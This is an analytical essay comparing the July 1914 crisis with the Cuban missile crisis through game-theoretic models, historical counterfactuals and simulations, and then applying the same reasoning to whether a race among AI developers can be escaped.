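The first challenger resembles Vienna as Zagare describes it, and the second resembles Khrushchev. Either could be broadly confident that the defender would concede, so evidence that a government expected no resistance doesn't show what it would do if it met resistance.

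The table assumes that every defender willing to resist does so. In the full model, a defender unwilling to fight an all-out war has to consider whether the challenger will escalate. If the first challenger were certain to escalate, this defender would do better to concede at once than to resist and back down later, so it resists only some of the time. If it resists half the time, *q* for the first challenger becomes 4/(4 + 8), or one third, and escalating is worth the same as stopping. The challenger then escalates with some probability short of certainty. In Zagare's solution, even given Vienna's beliefs, war was possible but not certain, and the most likely result at the outset was that Russia would concede.

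Now let all-out war be worth −10, to represent nuclear destruction. Escalation pays only if

0.6(1 − *q*) − 10*q* > 0.4,

which puts the threshold at about 2%. Even the first challenger, with a *q* of 20%, now stops. With these stakes Khrushchev would not have needed to believe that the Americans would probably fight, only that there was more than about a one in fifty chance of it. The model can therefore explain the different endings by different beliefs, by nuclear weapons or by both, and the two outcomes do not tell us which explanation is right.

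Nuclear weapons can also lower *q*, because they make all-out war worse for the defender too and so give a challenger more reason to doubt that the defender would choose it. If this doubt reduced *q* from 60% to 5%, the challenger would still stop, but at 1% it would escalate. LeMay's confidence that the Soviet Union would not dare respond shows that someone could hold such a belief in 1962. He was advising the defender, but whichever side escalates first takes the same kind of gamble.

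A challenger may make the original demand even when the stakes are extreme. Suppose a concession is worth 1 to the challenger, the status quo 0.7, and backing down after meeting resistance 0.4. A challenger that expects an 80% chance of concession, and plans to back down if it meets resistance, can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 from making the demand. It will refrain only if it thinks resistance is more than 50% likely. This helps to explain how Khrushchev could fear nuclear war and still send the missiles. The calculation leaves out accidents and the possibility that the defender will escalate immediately, though, and either would make the demand less attractive.

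### What Vienna wanted and what it expected

Levy put more weight on what governments wanted. According to Zagare, Levy argued that both Austria-Hungary and Germany preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace. Levy inferred Austria-Hungary's preference from its efforts to avoid mediation throughout the crisis. Zagare replies that Austria-Hungary would have behaved the same way if it preferred a negotiated peace to a continental war but did not believe that Russia would intervene.

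Zagare's objection applies to any explanation that infers preferences from choices and then uses those preferences to explain the same choices. He instead assumes a general ranking of outcomes in advance and checks whether conduct fits it. This reduces the circularity but does not remove it, because he still has to establish what each government believed. If the main evidence that Berchtold expected Russia to back down is that he went on with the war, then using that expectation to explain his decision is also circular.

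With the illustrative numbers, placing a low value on a negotiated peace can easily substitute for believing that Russia will stay out. If a negotiated peace is worth 0.4 to Vienna, it escalates only when *q* is below a third. If a negotiated peace is worth only 0.1, the threshold rises to about 83%, so Vienna could escalate even if it thought Russia would probably fight. And if Levy is right that Vienna preferred all-out war to a negotiated peace, it would escalate whatever it expected from Russia.

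Zagare has some direct evidence about beliefs. The Italian ambassador in St Petersburg reported in mid-July that Austria-Hungary expected Russia to protest but not to protect Serbia by force. On the night of 31 July, after Russia had ordered general mobilization, Conrad telegraphed Moltke that Vienna was "not sure yet whether Russia is merely threatening" and would not let itself be diverted from Serbia. But the telegram shows only that Vienna was uncertain, not that it was confident Russia would back down. Conrad also had a reason to play down the Russian threat, because he wanted to fight Serbia and Moltke wanted him to mobilize against Russia. Unlike Zagare, Herwig writes that decision-makers in every country recognized the dangers of what they were doing.

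If Berchtold was merely unsure about Russia and went ahead anyway, he probably placed little value on a negotiated peace. That fits his refusal of the Halt in Belgrade. Levy's explanation therefore seems stronger than Zagare's for Vienna. It is weaker for Berlin, because Bethmann Hollweg's messages urging restraint would make little sense if the whole German government had preferred a continental war. Zagare rejects the suspicion that these messages were only an alibi.

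The German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany deliberately provoked the war in a bid for world power. Zagare concedes that if Fischer is right, Russia and France could not have deterred Germany without British help, however clearly they had shown that they would fight. Germany's beliefs about whether they would fight would then hardly have mattered. Zagare's model shows that war could have started without such a bid, but this does not prove that Germany wasn't making one.

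### Optimism on both sides

Zagare's account depends on Vienna misjudging Russia. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, asks how enemies can go to war when each knows that the other is ready to fight. One familiar answer is that both expect to win, but if a state attacks only when it has favorable information about the balance of power, its eagerness should make its opponent less confident.

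Debs's solution is that a state may also attack because it is highly resolved, even if it expects to lose. Its opponent then can't tell whether resolve or good military prospects led it to attack. Suppose a state is equally likely to have good or bad news about its military chances. If it always attacks after good news and never after bad, its opponent knows from an attack that the news was good. If it also attacks half the time after bad news, the chance that an attack followed good news falls to two thirds (0.5/0.75). If it attacks whatever the news, the chance stays at 50% and the opponent learns nothing from the attack.

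Debs argues that Russian officials in July 1914 lacked confidence in victory but preferred war because of their resolve. Russia's French allies and German enemies both celebrated its general mobilization because it justified their own offensive plans. Debs's account fits the last days of July better than Zagare's model, in which the challenger escalates because it hopes the defender will back down. By 31 July German leaders had little doubt that Russia would fight, and they went ahead anyway. However, the celebrations are weak evidence of optimism about winning, because a government that has given up on peace may welcome a chance to blame its enemy, whatever it expects on the battlefield.

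Neither account explains why Austria-Hungary wanted to destroy Serbia's power. A later model may help. In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, Debs (2024) argues that a much stronger state may go to war to crush a weaker opponent and so avoid making concessions to it later. Austria-Hungary's fear that Serbia would attract the empire's own Slavs resembles this motive. The stronger state also hopes its enemy can't survive the first battle, so it can be optimistic about a local war while other powers are still deciding whether to join.

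### Two players for five powers

Zagare admits that treating each alliance as one player is not "entirely consistent with the known facts". The simplification matters most after Russia's partial mobilization, because at that point his explanation of the war requires Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together form the challenger, to disagree. If Berlin had controlled the challenger's decision, the model would point toward a limited conflict, as in 1962. But a two-player game cannot represent a German threat to withdraw the blank cheque, which might have given Berlin that control.

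Germany had used that kind of influence before. In *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), an exchange among historians, John Röhl argues that the threat of British intervention deterred Germany at the last minute in December 1912. Three days later, he says, the loss of German support dissuaded Austria-Hungary from attacking Serbia. If he is right, two relationships that the game omits, Britain's with Germany and Germany's with Austria-Hungary, had prevented a war nineteen months before July 1914.

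Zagare leaves Britain out because he wants to explain only the continental war. He says adding it would not change his argument, but the example suggests it could. If British entry lowered the value of all-out war from 0 to −1, the threshold for escalation would fall from 33% to 12.5%, and a challenger with a *q* of 20% would stop. Whether this would have helped in July 1914 depends on whether Vienna cared about British entry as much as Berlin did.

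Zagare also follows Trachtenberg in holding that Russia's partial mobilization, not the British warning, changed Bethmann Hollweg's mind, which supports his focus on Russia. But the Kaiser had already proposed the Halt in Belgrade after reading Serbia's reply to the ultimatum, so surprise at Russian resistance can't fully explain Germany's change of course.

The model also omits Germany's decision after Russia's general mobilization. In the game, the defender's counter-escalation leads directly to all-out conflict, and the challenger has no further move. Zagare acknowledges the inconsistency but considers it harmless because Germany was almost certain to respond. Historians who blame Germany would object that its response is the decision that needs explaining.

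A separate problem is that the model allows more than one equilibrium under the same conditions. An equilibrium here is a combination of strategies and beliefs in which neither player could do better by acting differently and each learns what it can from the other's moves. Zagare assumes that the challenger is probably hard and sets aside one family of equilibria as implausible, which still leaves five. In one, the challenger always makes a demand and the defender always concedes. This equilibrium exists under all conditions, alongside exactly one of the other four. Two of those four keep the status quo, one allows a limited conflict and one allows an all-out war.

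Zagare matches each crisis to an equilibrium by asking which one fits the beliefs and actions in the historical record. The model therefore helps organize an explanation and check its logic, but it could not have predicted the outcome from the structure of the crisis alone. It is most useful for showing historians which beliefs to look for. Khrushchev's beliefs are easier to document than his reason for adopting them, since no single piece of information seems to have changed his mind.

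The assumption that the challenger is probably hard is also less convincing for 1962 than for 1914. It would mean that Khrushchev preferred nuclear war to backing down after an American attack, although he told his colleagues that he wanted to avoid war. LeMay based his advice on the opposite assumption, that the challenger was soft. If the challenger is probably hard, the defender does not escalate at its first move in any of the five remaining equilibria, yet both defenders came close to doing so. The Tsar approved general mobilization on 29 July before settling for a partial one, and Kennedy initially leaned toward an air strike.

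## Other crises, counterfactuals and simulated reruns

The Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911, the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 and the Balkan crises of 1912–13 resemble July 1914 more closely than the missile crisis does. Nobody had nuclear weapons, and the great powers, their alliances, their war plans and most of their leaders were much the same as in 1914, yet only July 1914 led to a general war. Zagare also applied his game to the Bosnian crisis.

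In *First World War*, Mulligan raises the same puzzle for a longer period. If the international system was so militarized, why had the great powers kept the peace for forty-four years after 1871? If the chance of a general war had been 10% each year, a peace that long would have had only about a 1% chance. At 2% a year, it would have had about a 41% chance. Either the lasting conditions people blame for the war were less dangerous than they look in hindsight, or something made them more dangerous shortly before 1914.

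### What had changed by 1914

In *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021), Levy and Mulligan compare the July Crisis with earlier crises. They point to changes in the Balkans and to the death of Franz Ferdinand, whom they consider the strongest advocate of peace in Vienna.

The Balkan changes began when Italy occupied Ottoman Tripoli in September 1911. Serbia, Bulgaria and Greece then attacked the Ottomans, who were still fighting Italy, and drove them almost entirely out of Europe. Serbia doubled its territory and population. With Russian backing, it then tried to organize a Balkan alliance against Austria-Hungary and stirred up unrest inside Austria-Hungary itself. Romania, Austria-Hungary's secret ally, also seemed likely to defect. The ministers who met in Vienna in July 1914 therefore had more reason to fear Serbia than their predecessors had in 1909.

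Russia had changed too, and the 1909 crisis, though it ended peacefully, had made the one in 1914 more dangerous. Lebow, in the chapter *Contingency, Catalysts and Nonlinear Change*, argues that humiliation in 1909 led Russia's leaders to resolve never to back down like that again, and that cabinet changes in 1914 strengthened this resolve. German leaders missed the change and hoped to repeat their success of 1909.

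In the chapter *The Role of Necessary Conditions in the Outbreak of World War I*, written before his article with Mulligan, Levy argues that Germany's preventive motive grew as the country approached the point at which its leaders could no longer be confident of winning a two-front war. He calls this motive probably the most important single reason why a general war came in 1914 and not in an earlier crisis.

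Germany's fear of Russia helps explain why Berlin supported a war, and Serbia's growth helps explain why Vienna wanted one. But Serbia had already grown by the end of the Balkan Wars, and the crises of 1912 and 1913 still ended in diplomatic settlements that Germany supported. So Serbia's growth was not enough to cause a war without a change in Berlin, Vienna or both.

### The Archduke as an opponent of war

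Franz Ferdinand had almost as much influence on defence as the emperor, because he was the heir, knew military affairs and had contacts throughout the armed forces. He wanted to extend Austro-Hungarian power in the Balkans, but not at the risk of fighting Russia. He warned that such a war would bring down the Romanovs, the Habsburgs or both. He was convinced that an attack on Serbia would draw Russia in. He also thought his own army was unready, and expected Italy to desert the alliance and Germany to find an excuse to stay out. He planned to reorganize the empire when he became emperor, and a war would have made that impossible.

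Lebow develops a counterfactual proposed by the historian Samuel Williamson, in which the assassin kills Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, instead of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. The attack would then have removed a member of the war party and spared Franz Ferdinand, the most powerful opponent of war. He and Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, disliked each other and disagreed about almost everything, so their joint opposition would have carried unusual weight. Berchtold would probably have been cautious, and the emperor would probably have sided with Franz Ferdinand and Tisza. Vienna would also have consulted Germany through Franz Ferdinand, a friend of the Kaiser's, rather than through the hawks in its own foreign ministry.

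The case that Vienna would have acted differently in July if Franz Ferdinand had lived is persuasive, partly because he had opposed war during the Balkan Wars. The murder at Sarajevo was unusual because it gave Vienna a reason to attack Serbia and also killed the person most likely to argue against doing so. A different provocation would probably have left him in place. But his influence depended on the elderly emperor Franz Joseph continuing to listen to him, and he might have changed his mind if Serbia had gone on challenging the empire.

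### Sparks and streetcars

*A Streetcar Named Sarajevo* (2003), by the political scientist William Thompson, compares the assassination of the Archduke to a streetcar, because a passenger who misses one can soon catch another. On this view, the assassination explains the date of the war, but rivalries among the great powers would have turned some other incident into a war if the Archduke had survived. The image comes from McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser, who in 1965 used an attack on American barracks at Pleiku to argue for the sustained bombing of North Vietnam. He later likened such attacks to streetcars, because he could count on another one when he needed a pretext.

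A structural argument can be right that war was likely over a period even if no single crisis was likely to cause one. If each of five crises independently has a 30% chance of bringing a general war, the chance that all five pass peacefully is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one war is about 83%. Using the argument to predict war in each crisis would still give the wrong forecast most of the time.

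| Chance of war in each crisis | At least one war in five crises | Four peaceful crises, then war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 67% | 8.2% |
| 30% | 83% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 97% | 3.1% |

The last column gives the probability of what happened, counting 1912–13 as one crisis. This probability is similar for a 10% and a 30% risk of war per crisis, although the two risks imply very different chances of war over the whole period.

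The risk may also have risen from one crisis to the next. If it was 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% in the first four crises and 60% in July 1914, the chance of at least one war was 77%. The chance of the actual sequence, four crises without war and then a war, was 35%, much higher than for any constant risk, but figures chosen in hindsight can fit any sequence.

Colaresi and Thompson (2002), in *Strategic Rivalries, Protracted Conflict, and Crisis Escalation*, start from the idea that conflict between established rivals works differently from other conflict. If so, treating the crises as independent is a mistake and could bias the result in either direction. Russia's humiliation in 1909 made it less willing to retreat in 1914, whereas the successful conference of 1912–13 showed the governments a way to settle their disputes.

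The chance of a later war also depends on how many more crises would have followed. From 1905 to 1913, a serious crisis came roughly every two years. If Germany's reasons for a preventive war would have faded by 1916 or 1917, avoiding war in 1914 might have left time for only one or two more crises. If each had a 30% chance of leading to war, two would have raised the total chance to 51%.

Levy doubts that German leaders would have waited for an opportunity to arise by chance. They knew that their military position was getting worse, so he expects that they would have found another opportunity for war before it was too late. This is the strongest support for the streetcar argument, but that argument requires a government that already wants a war, as Bundy already wanted to bomb North Vietnam. Moltke and Conrad already wanted war. This is less true of Berchtold, who in June 1914 was starting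 a diplomatic campaign to improve Austria-Hungary's position in the Balkans, and nobody involved was talking of war.

### Three chains of causes

Lebow traces the war to three largely independent chains of causes. Germany feared that it would soon be unable to defeat France and Russia one at a time. Austria-Hungary feared Serbia and the effect of Slavic nationalism on its population. Russia's leaders, after defeat by Japan, revolution in 1905 and humiliation in 1909, feared what another retreat would do to them at home and abroad. In his view, the war required all three fears to become acute at about the same time. If the changes of mind in Vienna and Berlin had come even two years apart, Austria-Hungary would have been less determined to destroy Serbia, or Germany less willing to encourage the attempt.

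He compares this with a house fire. A draught from a badly sealed window blows a curtain into a candle, the owners are out, and the smoke alarm has a dead battery. Each of these has an ordinary explanation, but a new battery might have saved the house. An outcome that needs many separate causes to coincide is fragile, because removing any one of them prevents it, whereas an outcome that several causes could each produce is robust, because preventing it means blocking all of them.

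The chance of all three chains being acute in the same year depends heavily on how independent they were. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being acute in any year. If they are independent, the chance that all three coincide is 0.2³, or 0.8%, in a given year, and about 15% over twenty years if we treat the years as separate draws. But if the second chain has a 60% chance of being acute when the first is, and the third has a 60% chance when both others are, the yearly chance rises to 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 7.2%, and the twenty-year chance to about 78%.

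Lebow's own history contains several links between the chains. Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia caused Russia's humiliation in 1909. Austria-Hungary's apparent decline made Germany more afraid of fighting alone, and Russia threatened both allies. These links make the coincidence of 1914 less surprising than he suggests. But Italy's attack on Tripoli had little to do with German fears of Russian railways, and it set off the Balkan Wars that made Serbia a greater threat. If Italy had held back, as many Italians wanted, Vienna's crisis might have come years later.

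Lebow also argues that not just any incident could have started the war. The murder of an heir to the throne offended both emperors personally and won Austria-Hungary sympathy across Europe, including among German workers. Bethmann Hollweg thought he could not fight without the support of the Social Democrats, the workers' party. In February 1913 Moltke had discouraged Conrad from attacking Serbia, arguing that Germans would not support a war that Austria-Hungary provoked against a seemingly conciliatory opponent.

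Some of these requirements would have been easier to meet than others. Few incidents could have affected the two emperors so strongly. But the Social Democrats supported the war largely because they believed that Russia, whose government they detested, was the aggressor, so another crisis in which Russia mobilized first could also have won the chancellor their support. Any historical event also looks irreplaceable if we describe it in enough detail, so we can't assume that the war required everything Sarajevo provided.

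### Testing a small change

Lebow uses what he calls minimal-rewrite counterfactuals, which change one small thing without assuming anything that was impossible at the time. The archduke's car stopped in front of Princip because the procession had taken a wrong turn. Keeping it on the planned route is a plausible change, since royal processions usually follow their routes. We can be less confident about how European politics would have developed over the following years.

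Levy examines a counterfactual closer to the outbreak of war, in which Russia waits to mobilize. Austria-Hungary could not invade Serbia before 12 August, and the more of its army it committed there, the weaker it would be against a Russian attack. Russia could therefore have postponed even a partial mobilization for several days without abandoning Serbia. The German government also wanted Russia to look like the aggressor, so it had reason not to mobilize first. On 29 July Moltke declined to support the war minister's proposal to proclaim a "threatening danger of war", a step short of mobilization. A Russian delay might therefore have given Bethmann Hollweg more time to press Vienna.

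The same change could have removed the reason for that pressure. Levy notes that without Russia's early military measures, Grey might not have issued the warning that led Germany to restrain Austria-Hungary. A common error in counterfactuals is to remove an event but keep its helpful consequences. Here, that error would make a doubtful chance of peace look nearly certain.

The Italian historian Luigi Albertini, whom Levy cites, thought that Bethmann Hollweg might still have saved the peace on 30 July by threatening not to help Austria-Hungary under the alliance. Berchtold had doubts about general mobilization the next day, and Albertini left open whether stronger German pressure would have stopped him. This counterfactual is better defined than one that imagines a wiser chancellor or a calmer Europe, because it specifies a decision, a date and a means of influence. But we can't infer from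 it whether the settlement would have survived the next crisis, and Levy doubts that it would.

He judges that the mistakes of July had modest effects compared with the incentives and constraints already in place. He concedes that other individuals might have produced a different outcome, and that nobody can confirm such claims with much confidence. He also cites the missile crisis as an example of successful management that still involved many misperceptions and perhaps some luck. He suggests that, to show that bad management caused the war in 1914, researchers should look for crises with equally incompatible aims and equally tight constraints that skilful leaders settled.

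### Fifteen crises since 1815

Earlier comparisons of many crises, including Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's *Conflict Among Nations* (1977) and James Richardson's *Crisis Diplomacy* (1994), concentrated on bargaining. Vasquez and Owsiak follow Richardson in using case studies, but they also ask whether factors statistically linked to war influenced the decisions in each case. They look for ways leaders could have avoided the wars that occurred, and ask how the peaceful crises might have led to war.

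Seven of their crises led to war between major states: those before the Crimean War, the Italian war of 1859, the Franco-Prussian War and the Russo-Japanese War, as well as July 1914, Danzig in 1939 and Pearl Harbor. Four others from before 1945 did not: the Eastern crisis of 1839, the Bosnian crisis, the second Moroccan crisis and Munich. The four from the nuclear era did not either: the Berlin crises, the missile crisis, the "Cod Wars" over fishing between Britain and Iceland, and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and the war against Ukraine that grew out of it.

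If nuclear weapons made no difference and the seven wars were distributed at random among the fifteen crises, the chance of all seven falling among the eleven earlier ones would be about 5%. Excluding the Cod Wars, which hardly belong with the others, raises the chance to about 10%. This supports the nuclear explanation of 1962, but only weakly, because the researchers did not choose the crises at random.

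Individual crises from the list are more useful, because they separate factors that the comparison of 1914 and 1962 cannot.

| Crisis | Great powers | Nuclear weapons | Armed attack on the smaller party? | War between great powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern crisis, 1839 | Several | No | Yes | No |
| Bosnian crisis, 1908–09 | Several | No | No | No |
| July 1914 | Several | No | Yes | Yes |
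| Missile crisis, 1962 | Two | Yes | No | No |
| Crimea and Ukraine, from 2014 | Arguably several | Yes | Yes | No |

In the crisis that began in 1839, Britain and Austria attacked Muhammad Ali, the ruler of Egypt, who was fighting his overlord, the Ottoman sultan. France threatened war but decided against it. A general war therefore does not always follow when a crisis involves several great powers without nuclear weapons and an attack on a smaller party. France could back down without fearing for its survival, whereas Russia in 1914 had to consider both Germany and its own earlier humiliation.

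Ukraine is in some ways a better case than Cuba for testing the effect of nuclear weapons. Like Serbia in 1914, Ukraine was attacked by a larger neighbour and had no treaty obliging a great power to fight for it. NATO did not send its forces to fight Russia. Fear of nuclear war is a plausible reason, but governments sometimes abandoned smaller partners before nuclear weapons existed, as France did in 1840.

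### Running the crisis again

A simulation can change one condition and keep the rest the same, which is impossible with real events. In 1967 Charles and Margaret Hermann attempted to simulate the outbreak of the First World War with human players, and in 1970 Robert Smith published a computer simulation of presidential decisions during the missile crisis.

Human players lose nothing when an imaginary empire collapses, they don't share the assumptions of 1914, and anyone who recognizes the crisis knows how it ended. Organizers can disguise the countries, but if they remove too many details, the exercise no longer simulates the July Crisis. Running it often enough to estimate the chance of war is also expensive. If ten runs produced five wars, the true chance under the rules of the simulation could still be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

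Language models make it easy to run a simulation many times. An early attempt, *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), used several interacting models to simulate the world wars. Models have become much more capable since then, but the main problem remains that they have been trained on many accounts of how these crises ended.

Suppose a model recognizes July 1914 in 80% of runs and always produces a war when it does. In the other 20%, the outcome depends only on the situation described. If that situation really has a 30% chance of leading to war, 86% of all runs will end in war. If the real chance is 90%, 98% will. A difference of 60 percentage points in the real chance of war shrinks to 12 in the results, and a researcher who did not know how often the model had recognized the crisis could not calculate the real chance from them.

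Changing the names may not stop a model from recognizing July 1914, since the murder of an heir followed by an ultimatum to a small neighbour is easy to identify. Peaceful results are also ambiguous, because developers train many models to be helpful and avoid violence, whereas Conrad pressed for war. A thousand runs are not a thousand independent tests, because they share one model and one set of instructions, and whoever writes those instructions decides how much Vienna fears Serbia.

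Researchers could learn more by changing a single condition, such as whether Franz Ferdinand is alive, and comparing the results. Even then, the model's training data may include Williamson's argument that the archduke would have prevented the war. An invented crisis would avoid this problem, but nobody knows what real leaders would have done in it.

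## The argument that an AI race cannot be escaped

Structural explanations of 1914 hold that other leaders in the same position would probably have gone to war too. Some writers apply the same reasoning to the companies and governments developing artificial intelligence. Each might prefer to go slowly, because a very capable system could escape its makers' control or help someone build a weapon. But none can be sure that its rivals will also go slowly, and one that falls behind may never catch up. Each is therefore under race pressure, the incentive to develop AI faster or less carefully than it would without rivals. Replacing the head of a company or government would change nothing, because the successor would face the same rivals.

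### Why caution seems impossible

The argument usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at almost all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four assumptions behind the argument before criticizing it: someone could build AGI soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, a nation's safety depends on who that is, and at least one rival is racing or soon will be. If all four are true, a government that slows down gives up its own safety without preventing AGI, because the rival builds it anyway.

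Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments would not agree on limits even if they understood the danger. He thinks that a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that being a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. Recognizing AI's power would therefore make a treaty more attractive but also make each side more eager to break it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, name the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen as others who have argued that a rival will press ahead if one side slows down.

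The writer Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AI. A state can build nuclear weapons and never use them. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, building it and using it are the same act, and a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that there is "no pause button". The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him in order to disagree.

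Ferguson (2026), a technology investor with stakes in many AI companies, argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that reliable verification is nearly impossible in practice because developers can hide or falsify software and training data. Inspections would also let each side spy on the other's most valuable systems. He expects neither the United States nor China to accept limits on AGI while other countries and several companies are pursuing it too.

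Better inspection methods could weaken Ferguson's objection, but they would not answer Aschenbrenner and Ash if each side would rather race even when it knows the other is being careful.

### From railways to AI

The comparison with 1914 entered this debate early. In 2019, people who worried about AI mostly discussed misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added structural risk, in which a technology can lead people to make dangerous choices by changing their situation, even though it works as intended and nobody misuses it. Their example was the European railway system of 1914. On a well-known interpretation, its interlocking schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged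 that scholars still debate how much the railways mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

They also described the same kind of pressure inside a company. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. The car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. More careful engineers might have left the brake on, but they would have risked their jobs.

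July 1914 is better evidence for structural risk than for the assumption that no individual can change that risk. The German timetable narrowed the government's choices, but events might have gone quite differently if Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914, or if the president in 1962 had agreed with LeMay. Whether one person can change the risk therefore needs to be investigated in each case.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not think that structural risks were inescapable either. They cited two agreements that governments reached because they shared a danger: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

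### A race between two players

Suppose two developers each choose between caution and racing. If both are cautious, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because a disaster is more likely. A developer that is cautious while its rival races gets 0. The argument depends on how much a developer gains by racing while its rival is cautious.

| Your payoff | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
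|---|---|---|
| You are cautious | 3 | 0 |
| You race, if racing alone is worth 4 | 4 | 1 |
| You race, if racing alone is worth 2 | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will be cautious can still gain by racing.

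Racing alone might be worth only 2, because the winner hurried and may lose control of what it built. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is cautious. Caution is then worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so caution is better when *p* is above one half. A developer that puts *p* at 60% expects 1.8 from caution and 1.6 from racing, while one that puts it at 40% expects 1.2 from caution and 1.4 from racing. The same two developers could therefore settle into mutual caution or a race, depending on what each expects of the other.

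| Value of racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed for caution |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 33% |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 2.5 | More than 67% |
| 3 or more | No level is enough |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the version in which racing alone is worth 4. They lower this to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate its rivals, who could steal its model, sabotage its data centres or stay close enough behind to defend themselves. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in a narrow sense. At 3, racing still does as well as caution against a cautious rival and better against a racing one, so a developer with any doubt about its rival would still race. Caution becomes worthwhile only if racing alone is worth less than 3. They come close to this when they note that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, but they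 don't include this in their numbers.

The example also shows why the claim that it doesn't matter who is in charge is partly right. Suppose both developers are cautious and value racing alone at 2. If one of them appoints a chief executive who values it at 4, he will race, and the other developer will race as soon as it expects him to. But a cautious chief executive who takes over during a race can't end it by himself, because he also has to convince the rival that he will stay cautious. One person can therefore start a race more easily than stop one.

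### How dangerous winning would have to be

Other recent models try to work out when racing alone becomes worse than mutual caution. In the version of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence. A safe victory is worth *W*, losing control costs *D*, and *q* is the chance that the winner loses control. Racing alone is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when

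*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If disaster is as bad as victory is good, *q* must be above 50%, roughly the figure Ash gave. The threshold falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

The post adds that the fear of losing to a rival never turns this game into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but the fear does raise how much a developer must trust its rival before caution makes sense. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20% and disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. If losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good, a developer should be cautious when it is more than 44% confident that its rival will be cautious too. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be more than 62% confident.

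The same pattern appears in Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report on two competing countries. The first country to develop AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance of being first falls from one half to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

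(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, the gain from accelerating alone is 1.6. If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate. If it is 4, mutual caution can last if each country is more than 40% (1.6/4) confident that the other will be cautious. A race can also last, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will bear the cost anyway and may as well try to win.

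In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, one version of their formulas implies that both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they may both pause or both race. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other doesn't. When the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

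In this preprint, however, "pausing" amounts to developing superintelligence with the greatest possible care, so a state that pauses can still win. That is easier to accept than giving up superintelligence. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

In a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, two firms adjust their speed continuously while knowledge about safety advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen whenever the most capable system is ahead of that knowledge. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium in which firms respond just to their current positions. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and slowing to the pace of safety knowledge are both equilibria. At high levels, slowing down is the only equilibrium.

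Suppose progress at full speed raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety advances at 40% of full speed. If the firms start level with each other and safety starts level with them, slowing down together is more profitable than racing together only if racing carries at least a 6% annual risk of disaster. That threshold is high, partly because these firms count only their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower risk.

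Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs that motivate a race also make it dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals may go to war to prevent it, and a loss of control would be harder to survive. This reverses Aschenbrenner's argument that a government afraid of AI will also want to win. Both arguments can be partly right, because a more powerful technology increases both the prize and the danger. The outcome depends on which increases more, and none of these models measures that. They show that escaping a race is logically possible, but not that today's developers can do it.

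### Incentives, verification and speed

A structural explanation can also predict restraint. The nuclear explanation of 1962 does, and so does Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case. Someone who accepts a structural reading of both crises should therefore ask which features of the AI race could change.

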